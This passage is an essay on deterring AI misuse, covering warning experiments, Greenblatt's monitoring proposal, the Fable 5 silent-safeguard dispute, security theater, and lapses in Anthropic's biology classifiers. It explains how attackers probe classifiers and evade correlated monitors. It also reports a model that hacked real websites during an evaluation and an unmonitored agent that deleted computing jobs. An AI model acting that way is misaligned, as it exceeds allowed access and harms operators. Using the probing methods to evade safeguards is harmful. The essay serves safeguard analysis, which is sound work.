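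*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available, while other crimes hardly changed, which makes a general fall in crime a less likely explanation. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that after LoJack arrived, thefts fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles. In central cities, every three LoJacks prevented about one theft a year.

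Less than a tenth of the benefit went to the people who bought the hidden anti-theft device or their insurers. The rest went to other car owners, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. A visible precaution such as a deadbolt may instead shift crime to neighbors, since a burglar who sees it can try the house next door.

Some of the fall in theft may have come from jailing thieves rather than deterring them. Police made arrests three times as often when a stolen car had LoJack, and the device also helped them find 53 illegal workshops in Los Angeles that broke up stolen cars for parts.

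In some Mexican states, Ford put LoJack in certain new models and its dealers advertised which ones, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid. The published version of Gonzalez-Navarro's study, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for those cars fell by 48 percent. But thefts of the same models rose in states without LoJack, offsetting 18 percent of that reduction. For every 100 thefts that would otherwise have occurred in the protected states, there were 48 fewer there and about 9 more elsewhere, a net reduction of about 39.

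An AI company that announces monitoring deters some misuse and drives some to other companies. Its users don't know which of their conversations will get a close look, just as American car thieves didn't know which cars had a transmitter. But users know whose model they are using, so they can move to a company they think monitors less.

### Warnings at the moment of choice

Few people read usage policies, so announcing monitoring in one may not change what many users expect. A warning on the screen reaches people just as they are about to act.

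Jeremy Prichard and colleagues tested such warnings in Australia by setting up a functioning men's fitness website with a fake advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. People who clicked the advertisement didn't know they were in an experiment. Some went straight to the entrance page, and others, chosen at random, saw a warning first.

According to CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime-prevention programmes, 73 percent of the 100 people who saw no warning tried to enter. The rate was 48 percent among the 99 who read that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. A message that police might obtain IP addresses to track users worked about equally well.

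A second experiment, described in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), advertised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. It randomly assigned 528 people who clicked the advertisement to see either a warning or no warning. Without a warning, 60 percent tried to enter the site. A text warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime reduced this to 43 percent, and adding a short animation of a man being arrested reduced it to 38 percent.

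Fear of arrest may not be the whole explanation. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), which reports a third experiment, also tested messages that encouraged people to seek help. About three quarters of people who saw no message tried to enter, compared with 35 to 47 percent of those who saw a threatening or a therapeutic one. A pause to reconsider may be enough to deter some people. All three experiments measured a single click, so they can't show whether the people who turned back looked for similar material elsewhere.

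Larger studies on real services have millions of observations but weaker comparisons. From March 2022, Pornhub in the UK ran reThink, a chatbot with scripted replies, for people who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material. The chatbot appeared alongside a warning that had been introduced a year earlier. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports about 4.4 million warnings. Almost 82 percent of the roughly 2.2 million browsing sessions with a warning had only one.

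Without data from before the warning began, nobody knows how many people would have made just one such search anyway. The site also tracked sessions with browser cookies, so someone using private browsing could have looked like a new visitor each time.

A temporary shutdown of the chatbot offers a better comparison. Searches that triggered the warning made up 0.080 percent of all searches in July 2022, when the chatbot was on, and 0.088 percent in July 2023, when it was off for most of the month and only the warning remained. The warning's wording had also changed by then, so the chatbot may not account for the whole difference.

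Google has shown a warning above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material since 2013. In February 2025, it replaced a message in several countries that was mainly about reporting illegal material with one about the consequences of searching for it and where to get help. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared about 697,000 sessions in nine of those countries with 372,000 in countries where Google showed no warning. After the change, the share of sessions with a repeat search was 3.8 percentage points lower than the comparison predicted. This is the new warning's effect relative to the old one, so the effect of having any warning could be larger.

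Threats are less believable when users are anonymous. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine warning messages on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, where police can't easily trace users by their IP addresses. The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.7 to 15.7 percent, partly because the page also had a clearer layout. But the share of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably change with any of the messages. Ahmia already blocked these searches and showed a warning before the experiment, so this result doesn't mean that warnings have no effect there.

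The same project surveyed more than 6,000 people who had searched for such material. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on or changed their behaviour, according to Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026). That figure includes people who reflected on their behaviour but did not change it.

### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of getting caught raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the penalty itself, but people don't seem to weigh the two equally. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews decades of research on crime and concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024) also ranks certainty first, followed by the speed of punishment and then its severity.

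Some evidence comes from people who suddenly face harsher penalties. In Florida, offenders move from juvenile to adult courts at 18, but a study that Nagin considers especially careful found almost no drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect, with arrest rates about 20 percent lower among people whose next serious conviction could bring a sentence of 25 years or more than among similar people with one strike fewer. Nagin notes that the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

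The certainty of being caught deters people only if they expect an unpleasant consequence. In one trial, the threat of a short jail term persuaded people to pay overdue court fines. Two criminologists argue in *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge Blog, 2025) that the certainty, severity and speed of punishment interact, and that most research misses this. If so, an AI company that catches nearly everyone but imposes a trivial penalty may deter very few people.

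People also respond to the risk they see around them. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, police guarded the city's Jewish institutions around the clock. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car theft fell sharply where the guards were visible, but not appreciably outside that narrow area. Similarly, a company that visibly blocks biology requests may not deter anyone from using its model for fraud.

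### What carries over to AI services

In some ways, AI companies can deter misuse better than the police can. Software can check every conversation and block a request within seconds, so a response can be both very likely and fast. Companies can also show a warning before the user has received anything harmful, as the Australian experiments did.

Penalties for misusing a chatbot are much weaker than those for crime. Nagin suggests that arrest deters people partly because friends, family and employers may find out, but nobody else has to know about a chatbot ban. Trying again also carries less risk. A thief who steals a car without realizing it has a hidden LoJack tracker may go to jail, while someone who tests a chatbot's limits may lose only a free account and may learn from the block what to change.

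The warning studies also examined heavily stigmatised behaviour. A warning might similarly deter a curious teenager who asks for malware, but it is less likely to stop a fraud ring that treats lost accounts as a business expense.

There is very little direct evidence about what people do after an AI service refuses, warns or bans them. Clifford describes how a company might warn a user after repeated blocks, then reduce their access and finally ban them, but gives no figures on how users respond at each step. Most of the evidence comes from investigations, which mainly reveal people who kept going. The operator behind the chikungunya researchers' platform, for example, returned within days of a ban. Investigations can't show how often deterrence works, because someone who reads a warning and gives up leaves nothing to investigate.

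Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in half a year don't show whether its safeguards deter misuse. Companies could learn more from their logs, which should show whether people reword a refused request, change the subject or leave. But one company's logs can't distinguish users who gave up from those who switched to a competitor's app.

### Where misuse goes instead

After a ban, an attacker's easiest option is to open another account. If a replacement costs $20 and lasts for 1,000 requests, bans add two cents to the cost of each request, compared with $2 if the company catches the account after 10 requests. Faster detection therefore makes misuse more expensive even when the same person keeps coming back. Identity checks also raise the cost by making new accounts harder to get.

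Attackers can also move to another company. Tips between companies can make switching riskier, as when OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the person writing fake Kenyan opinions. If all the major companies monitored to a similar standard, a banned user would have less reason to switch. In Mexico, by contrast, thieves could find the same Ford models without LoJack in other states.

Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because a developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. Clifford cites a study in which researchers removed the safety training from several of Meta's Llama models for less than $200. Those models are old, but the low cost shows that their safeguards did little to make misuse harder.

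As with refusals, how much displacement matters depends on the quality of the alternative. A scammer who needs fluent messages may lose nothing by switching to an open-weight model, while someone who needs the most capable models may have to settle for worse help.

### Greenblatt's proposal

Most bans are a weak penalty, but a company could combine them with a real threat of prosecution. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written mostly by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, describes how this might work. It argues that companies could prevent catastrophic misuse even if determined users can jailbreak every model.

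Greenblatt's main example is a small group that wants to build a biological weapon but lacks expertise. He assumes the group would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of answers. The company would remove dangerous biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate biology model at perhaps five times the price. Users would have to show a passport or similar identification, which makes second accounts harder to open and prosecution easier.

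Several different monitors would then check the traffic. Some might see only the request or only the answer, and others might see a version with parts removed or reworded at random, so that an attacker couldn't design one prompt to fool them all. Human experts would read the most suspicious conversations. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the company would ban the user, alert the FBI and consider a lawsuit. The company would also ban users who attempted a jailbreak.

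The monitors don't have to be very good, because the attacker has to get past them many times. Suppose they catch each harmful request with a probability of only 5 percent, and the attacker needs 100 answers. The chance of catching the attacker at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4 percent

If 200 groups tried, about one would still succeed on average. Greenblatt proposes that the company respond to the number of attempts. For example, if more than three FBI investigations were open at once, it would shut down the biology model or make its monitoring much more reliable.

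The 99.4 percent figure depends on the monitors having an independent chance of catching each request. If they always caught 5 percent of attackers and never caught the other 95 percent, they would still catch 5 percent of requests on average, but 95 percent of attackers would finish. The varied monitors are meant to avoid this, but Karne's results suggest it could be difficult, since seven quite different monitors often missed the same indirectly worded requests.

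The number of answers an attacker needs matters just as much. Under the same assumptions, an attacker who needs only 10 has a 60 percent chance of escaping detection, and one who needs only one has a 95 percent chance. Greenblatt acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough, but doubts that they would help much with a biological weapon. Human reviewers also have to act before the attacker finishes, so he suggests pausing accounts that have many requests waiting for review.

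His plan for cybercrime is less strict, because thousands of people already work as hackers and a model would mainly make their work cheaper. He estimates that letting through no more than 100,000 cybercrime requests might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million, so the company wouldn't have to stop every attacker. But the company might not be able to require identification from everyone who uses its main model, and without it, bans and prosecution would be much less effective.

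Critics object that the plan may not work for more capable models. A model that is better than human experts at designing toxic molecules, for instance, might give dangerous help in a handful of answers. It would also attract governments and other well-resourced attackers, who have little reason to attack a model that only matches the experts they can hire. Greenblatt largely accepts this but replies that such models may arrive only after AI has transformed the world. The main exception he sees is a specialised biology tool that does most of the work itself, and he suggests that a person could check every request to a tool that narrow.

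That reply does not address attackers whom the police can't reach. A government can give its staff genuine passports and protect them from prosecution, and the group building rockets in northern Yemen had little reason to fear the FBI. Against such attackers, the proposal depends on detecting them in time and cutting off their access. It also offers no protection once an equally capable open-weight model is available, as Greenblatt himself says.

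AI companies have since adopted parts of this approach, including identity checks for some sensitive uses, layered monitoring and bans. They haven't shown that the threat of prosecution deters would-be attackers.

### Deterring honest users

The same calculation applies to people who mean no harm, and they may be easier to deter. A fraudster might expect to make $1,000, while someone idly curious about how nerve agents work gains very little from the answer. Even a slight fear of ending up on a list could outweigh that gain. Announced monitoring might therefore discourage curious people well before it discourages determined criminals.

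Monitoring can discourage legitimate use, which researchers call a chilling effect. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects less often after June 2013, when news reports revealed the scale of US government surveillance online. Reading such articles is legal, so the drop suggests that surveillance discouraged legitimate reading. But interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and page-view totals can't show why individual readers stayed away. Readers may also fear a government more than a company that can only close their account.

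Warnings can also reach people with no harmful intent. Google's warning appeared on about 20 million searches a month before the 2025 change, and Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the people searching were looking for news about abuse cases. Their study did not measure whether the warning discouraged these people from reading further. Similarly, an AI company can review a sample of flagged conversations to estimate how many were harmless, but it has no record of the questions people decided not to ask.

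Greenblatt thinks companies should tell users not to expect privacy when they send messages to powerful models, much as they wouldn't expect it when emailing a contractor. This would probably strengthen deterrence, but it would also give a patient or a lawyer a reason to leave out details needed for a good answer. A biology student who fears a mistaken ban might pay more for a competitor's model with looser checks, which would reward companies for monitoring less.

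## Whether users should be told when a safeguard acts

A company can tell the public that it monitors conversations without telling a particular user that a safeguard has changed their answer. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and dropped the practice within two days. The debate over that decision included most of the arguments for and against telling users.

### The Fable 5 dispute

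Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Its launch post listed the subjects that would trigger a visible fallback to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Another restriction appeared only in the 319-page system card, on page 13.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or building the software that trains a large model across many machines. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Rather than pass these requests to another model, Anthropic would change the prompt, adjust Claude's internal activations as it worked, or make small changes to its weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent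 of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

The system card gave two reasons. Anthropic did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service also banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it thought a technical measure would work better than a contract against people willing to break the rules. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

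AI researchers began objecting within hours. Anthropic announced late Wednesday evening that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 too, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic called the silent version "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised in a statement that frb1 reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. The changelog in the revised Anthropic *System Card* (2026) lists the change.

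Under the original design, users would have got an answer from Fable itself, which Anthropic had made worse at the task. Anthropic replaced this with a switch to a less capable model, which *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) wrongly describes as the original measure. The restriction on AI development remained, and Anthropic now also defended it on national security grounds, saying, for example, that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips.

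### The case for silence

Anthropic's defence starts from the fact that attackers can learn from a notice whether an attempt has worked. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company wrote.

Suppose a request contains sixteen phrases and the classifier reacts to only one. An attacker who sees a notice can find that phrase in four tests by repeatedly deleting half of the remaining candidates and checking whether the notice comes back. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answers. If the full-strength model solves the problem in one attempt out of five and the weakened model never does, a single failure is weak evidence that the safeguard acted. The full-strength model would fail 14 times in a row about 4 percent of the time, so the attacker might need 14 attempts per test, or up to 56 in all.

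Software can automate this kind of probing. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly alters a prompt according to whether Anthropic's classifiers flag it. Attackers in Anthropic's self-assessment test used blocks in the same way.

Not telling users when a safeguard acts slows probing but does not prevent it. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggested sending a few hundred requests that are sure to trigger the safeguard, to learn what weakened answers look like, and then treating any later answer of that quality as a refusal. Another replied that so many suspicious requests would form a pattern Anthropic could detect. That is an advantage of silent safeguards, but the pattern is harder to spot because honest users also run a hard question several times and keep the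 best answer.

Anthropic then argued that probing forces a company to use a broader trigger. If attackers can find wordings just outside the classifier's boundary, the company has to widen the boundary to include them, which also catches more legitimate users. Anthropic said that keeping the safeguard invisible had let it target the safeguard narrowly and release Fable quickly with very few false positives, and it warned that the visible version would produce more of them.

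Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of new models, accepts this reasoning in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He describes a visible downgrade as an "oracle" that lets everyone see what does and doesn't trigger the classifier.

Little data exists to test the claim about false positives. The 0.03 percent figure was an estimate of all affected requests, including those Anthropic meant to catch, so it isn't an error rate. The visible safeguards were much broader, with up to 5 percent of Fable sessions involving a fallback at launch, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But they covered different subjects, and Anthropic counted sessions rather than requests, so comparing the two figures can't show how much of the extra breadth was due to visibility. The visible version of the AI-development safeguard also had little time to produce results. Bike4Mind's *Claude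 Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US export-control directive.

A visible safeguard can be narrowed after launch. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier triggers far less often than the launch version, and its fallbacks are still visible. But more capable models can require broader safeguards again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but also a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model is better at it.

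*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises another problem with the argument for silence. If hiding a safeguard makes it harder to beat, the best place to hide one would seem to be biology or cybersecurity, where misuse could be most dangerous. Anthropic's statement suggests a partial answer. Visible safeguards take time to make robust and the company wanted to release Fable quickly, so silence may have been a substitute for a classifier that was not ready.

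### The case against silence

A user who gets a refusal can ask a colleague or try another model, but one who gets a weakened answer may act on it instead. For example, an engineer might spend a week running training software that Claude wrote badly on purpose, then blame their own design when it performs poorly.

The safeguard could also have effects Anthropic did not intend. Anthropic said early prototypes made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning. The company expected the launch version to affect little besides frontier LLM development, but a user who got worse code on an ordinary task would have had no way to find out why.

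Users would have found it hard to notice even a complete change of model if the safeguard had stayed invisible. After Anthropic made it visible, one commenter reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the commenter would not have known without the notice. This looks like one of the extra false positives Anthropic had warned about, and the commenter could report it only because of the notice.

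Silent changes also make it harder to evaluate a model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. The two models share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, and Anthropic could report that 20.9 percent of Fable's trials had fallen back to Opus 4.8. If the safeguard had weakened those trials silently, an outside tester would have seen a lower score with no explanation. Anthropic could have blamed any disappointing result on its safeguards, as another commenter pointed out, and nobody outside the company could have checked that claim.

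Users cannot appeal a decision they don't know about. When Anthropic switched to visible fallbacks, it told users how to report mistaken ones, including through an appeal form for API requests. Visible mistakes are also easy to publicise. A writer at Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" on the day after launch and got a downgrade. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. If the safeguard were silent, Anthropic would not receive most of these reports. It could also widen the trigger later, and users could not distinguish that from a general decline in quality.

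The most serious objection concerns Anthropic's motives. The company sells access to its models and competes with some of the people it was restricting. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, asked in his newsletter Interconnects why AI research did not get a visible classifier as the other subjects did, and argued that the measure seemed far more about protecting Anthropic's market position than about safety. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior".

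Anthropic may have been sincere about safety, but notifying users would have made its motives easier to judge. If every restricted request were labeled, researchers could compare what Anthropic restricts with the danger it describes. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the policy would weaken Claude's help with AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research. Anthropic's stated target was much narrower, but nobody outside the company could check whether the safeguard stayed within it.

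Mowshowitz defends Anthropic's right to keep Claude from helping its competitors, and he thinks the silent version affected answers less than any alternative that met the company's aims. He still considers it a serious mistake, because it makes people distrust many more answers than it changes. In his example, a silent safeguard affects 0.03 percent of requests but makes people worry about 3 percent of them. Out of 10 million requests, that is 3,000 weakened answers and 300,000 that someone has reason to doubt. He would rather have a visible fallback that affects ten times as many requests, or 30,000, because everyone else would know that their answers were unaffected.

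He also points out that every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects without saying so each time. But that training is part of the model everyone uses, so a researcher who tests it sees roughly what other users see. A safeguard that acts on selected requests can treat the researcher and other users differently.

### Ciphers, games and banks

One critic called Fable's silent safeguard "security by obscurity". The usual argument against obscurity comes from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key is secret. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing the whole system is slow and expensive.

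Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even when its design is public, only partly applies to a misuse classifier, which has no key. Classifiers are imperfect, and anyone who knows exactly what one flags can word a request to avoid it. The principle is therefore a weak reason to publish every threshold, but developers should still assume that determined attackers will eventually find the thresholds. Anthropic had already published the general design of its silent safeguard. Keeping the safeguard silent added protection only while attackers couldn't tell when it had acted, and they could have worked that out with enough attempts.

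Online games have used delay in a similar way for years. Valve, whose anti-cheat system protects games such as Counter-Strike, often waits before banning a cheater. If it banned cheaters immediately, the maker of a cheating program could tell which version Valve had detected. A later ban reveals less and can catch more of the program's customers, although honest players must put up with the cheating in the meantime.

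An AI company could delay banning the accounts in a spam operation, because a few more days of messages might do limited harm and help investigators find linked accounts. Continuing to answer questions about a dangerous pathogen during an investigation would be unsafe, but the company could block those answers immediately and still delay the ban.

Activision's anti-cheat system for Call of Duty goes further and can reduce the damage that a detected cheater's shots do. This is closer to what Anthropic planned for Fable but easier to defend. Weakening the shots immediately protects the other players in the match, and a mistake only spoils someone's game. The effects of a mistaken intervention in Fable could end up in a company's software or a published experiment.

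When a bank's fraud system stops a card payment, the customer finds out at the till, though the bank often doesn't explain what looked suspicious. Banks don't handle a suspicious transfer by sending half the money and showing the full amount on the statement.

US law also treats reporting a customer differently from refusing one. A suspicious activity report does not by itself deny a customer anything, and a bank that files one may not tell the customer, because a warning could help them hide evidence. But a lender that denies a loan application generally has to give specific reasons, at least if the applicant asks.

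In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. This case is harder to judge because the routing was meant to protect the user. OpenAI had announced the plan in general terms but did not clearly notify users of each switch. Some paying customers noticed a change in tone and complained that they were not getting the model they had picked. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

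The replacement model may well have given better answers to people in distress, and a message announcing that the system had detected a crisis could upset or embarrass someone. But OpenAI could have shown the model's name without giving a reason. Naming it only on request helps people who already suspect a switch and so least need to be told.

### Watching and weakening

A company can silently observe a conversation without changing the answer, or it can make the answer worse without telling the user. Observation can provide much of the security benefit of silence. In Anthropic's self-assessment test, for instance, background monitoring caught most attacks without showing the attackers which message had given them away. But observation cannot replace blocking when a single answer could do serious harm.

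A general announcement also works better for monitoring than for degradation. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule applies to most Fable users, so a customer who reads the policy knows roughly what will happen to their data. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of Fable because of the rule.

An engineer who read about the silent safeguard learned only that it would affect about 3 requests in 10,000, so they could either avoid Fable altogether or wonder whether each answer had been affected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes AI safety researchers who could not tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard and were extremely hesitant to use the model, even though some were working on the same risks that worried Anthropic.

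Silent monitoring reduces privacy, and fear of it may discourage harmless questions. A mistaken flag can also lead to a ban. But until the company acts on what it sees, the user can rely on the answers as much as anyone else can. The case for telling users becomes much stronger once monitoring leads the company to restrict an account or change what the model will do for that user.

### Delayed and partial notice

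A company can tell users immediately that an answer is limited without telling them exactly why. This addresses most of the critics' concerns and some of Anthropic's. Anthropic's visible fallback works roughly this way. An engineer knows not to treat the answer as Fable's best work, while an attacker still has to find out which phrase triggered the safeguard. But the attacker can see from the notice whether each prompt triggered it, which is enough to run the four tests in the earlier example.

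Delaying each notice by a day would stretch four tests in a row from a few minutes to four days. But an attacker could send sixteen versions at once, each missing a different phrase, and find the right one the next day. An honest engineer might spend that day building on a weakened answer. Delay therefore makes more sense for bans than for changes to answers.

Companies can also keep notifying users while making probing harder. Anthropic's charges for some blocked requests make probing more expensive, and its stricter filters for people who repeatedly break the rules can make it more difficult. The filters work best when the company can tell which accounts belong to the same person, since an attacker could otherwise spread the attempts over several accounts.

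Verified users could get a fuller explanation than anonymous ones. A security researcher whose identity and employer Anthropic has checked could learn which part of a request caused the block and tell the company if the classifier was wrong. Mowshowitz would welcome a way to help people with harmless work get past the classifier, but warns that attackers could use it too. Anyone who took over a verified account would get the same explanations, so the company would still have to watch for verified users who suddenly start testing the classifier's limits.

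## When a safeguard becomes security theater

A company that bans millions of accounts and runs several classifiers looks well defended, whether or not these measures stop harm. Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier's definition of "security theater" as measures that make people feel more secure "without doing anything to actually improve their ...". His example is an office lobby guard who checks that every visitor has a photo ID, which a thief can carry too.

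Schneier had by then conceded that security theater can be useful. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a hospital's electronic bracelets for newborns, which set off an alarm if someone carried a baby out of the ward. The US had about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, or one for every 375,000 births, so the bracelets could prevent very few. But they calmed parents whose fear was out of proportion to the risk, and Schneier thought that was worth the low cost. In his view, reassurance helps when it brings people's feelings closer to the facts. More often, he warned, politicians and companies use security theater to make people feel safer than they are.

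This defence works only if someone knows the real risk. A hospital can count abductions, but an AI company can't count the misuse it fails to notice, so it can't tell whether its customers worry too much or too little. The risk also changes with each new model. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of one of his talks, includes an objection from the audience that people may stay reassured after the danger has grown.

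### Removing a safeguard in secret

One test for theater is to imagine the company secretly removing the safeguard. If harm, the money and effort an attack takes, and the time needed to detect it would all stay the same, the safeguard is theater. A log that blocks nothing is not theater if it lets investigators find a fraud ring in a week instead of six months. The removal has to be secret so that the test measures the effect of the safeguard itself, not the deterrent effect of people believing in it.

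The test can undervalue backups. If two classifiers catch the same requests, removing either one changes nothing, even though removing both could be disastrous. A reviewer should therefore also consider what removing one would do if the other failed. A monitor that mostly flags requests the model already refuses is also a backup, useful mainly if the model stops refusing them.

### Refusals, disclaimers and blocks

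If a model refuses to name two household cleaners that give off toxic gas when mixed, a poisoner can read the warning on the bottle or use a search engine. The refusal delays the poisoner by perhaps a minute, so it is close to pure theater. It also withholds safety information from a parent who wants to know which bottles to keep apart. But refusing to combine scattered public facts into a working plan can be an obstacle, because a novice might need weeks to do that alone.

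A disclaimer attached to a harmful answer does even less. If a model writes a convincing phishing email and adds that it is for training purposes only, a thief can delete that line. The disclaimer also arrives with the harmful content, whereas the warnings in the Australian experiments appeared before people had received anything, when they could still change their minds. A disclaimer might make matters worse, since a sentence of refusal inside a harmful reply can lead some guard models to pass it as safe.

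Blocks that stop only honest users are harder to recognise, because each one looks like the classifier working as intended. One way to find them is to narrow a classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier, and check whether it still catches as many dangerous requests. If it does, the blocks that disappeared had been inconveniencing people without protecting anyone, but if it catches fewer, some of those blocks were part of a real safety margin.

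Defenders of weak measures can reply that most people who misuse a chatbot are not very determined. A teenager who wants a cruel fake message about a classmate may drop the idea after one refusal. Schneier considers tamper-resistant medicine packaging largely theater because a poisoner can inject poison through the seal with a syringe, but the seal might still stop someone who acts on impulse and doesn't have one.

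This argument is strong for harms that casual users can cause, such as harassment or a crude scam. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because anyone who gives up after one refusal was unlikely to build a weapon anyway. A refusal that is useful against casual users can therefore be theater against determined ones, so a company that defends it should specify whom it expects to stop.

### Logs, alerts and dead monitors

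A company can keep complete logs and still miss problems if nobody reads them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an Anthropic evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past activity. That case concerned a model's own behaviour, but unread logs of user activity would be equally useless for detecting misuse.

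Reading a small sample of requests helps, but more against long attacks than short ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that one of Anthropic's internal monitors checks 0.2 percent of certain traffic from models using tools. If a monitor picks requests at random at that rate, it has an 18 percent chance of checking at least one request from a 100-request attack and an 86 percent chance for a 1,000-request attack.

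Someone must also be responsible for reading and acting on alerts. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends alerts to the customer's security team, so the alerts help only if that team reads them. If a monitor flags a scam within a minute but reviewers take three weeks to reach it, the scammer can continue for those three weeks. The response can also be too narrow, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI banned an account but did not keep its user off ChatGPT.

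The hardest failure to notice is a monitor that has stopped running, because its alert queue is empty, just as it would be if there were no misuse. Anthropic said that misconfigured filters, meant to keep certain transcripts of Claude misbehaving out of its training data, let them through for "several model generations without anyone noticing". In another case, an AI agent that no monitor covered deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff learned about the agent from the damage.

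### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure of this kind in August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers its own models pose. The company uses outside contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers. In May 2025 it began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but The Next Web reports that these classifiers did not run on any of the contractor platforms' traffic until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

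The cause was a software setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. If the logging had stayed on, a growing list of unblocked dangerous requests might have alerted someone. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the disclosure, argues that logging should stay on even when blocking fails.

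The lack of flags could itself have been a warning. At the 0.05 percent flag rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags, or roughly 200 a day. Contractor traffic may differ from ordinary traffic, but a total of zero would be suspicious at almost any plausible rate. But someone would have had to look for flags from those platforms, and Anthropic had not treated the platforms as a source of risk.

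Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, who is paid to try to get harmful answers out of a model. A real attempt to get harmful answers would then have looked like ordinary work.

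Anthropic could later review the conversations with Claude Sonnet 5 only because it still had the transcripts. Sonnet flagged 62 contractor conversations, which staff read in full, and 378 from red-teaming, of which staff read 30 chosen at random. The review found no clearly concerning misuse, though staff found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use.

The review was least thorough for the red-teaming conversations, where an attacker could most easily have hidden. If 10 of the 378 conversations had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have had only a 57 percent chance of including at least one. The reviewer would then have had to tell it apart from the legitimate tests.

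Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning assumes a would-be attacker needs sustained help. Mowshowitz questions this in his discussion of biological weapons, because someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

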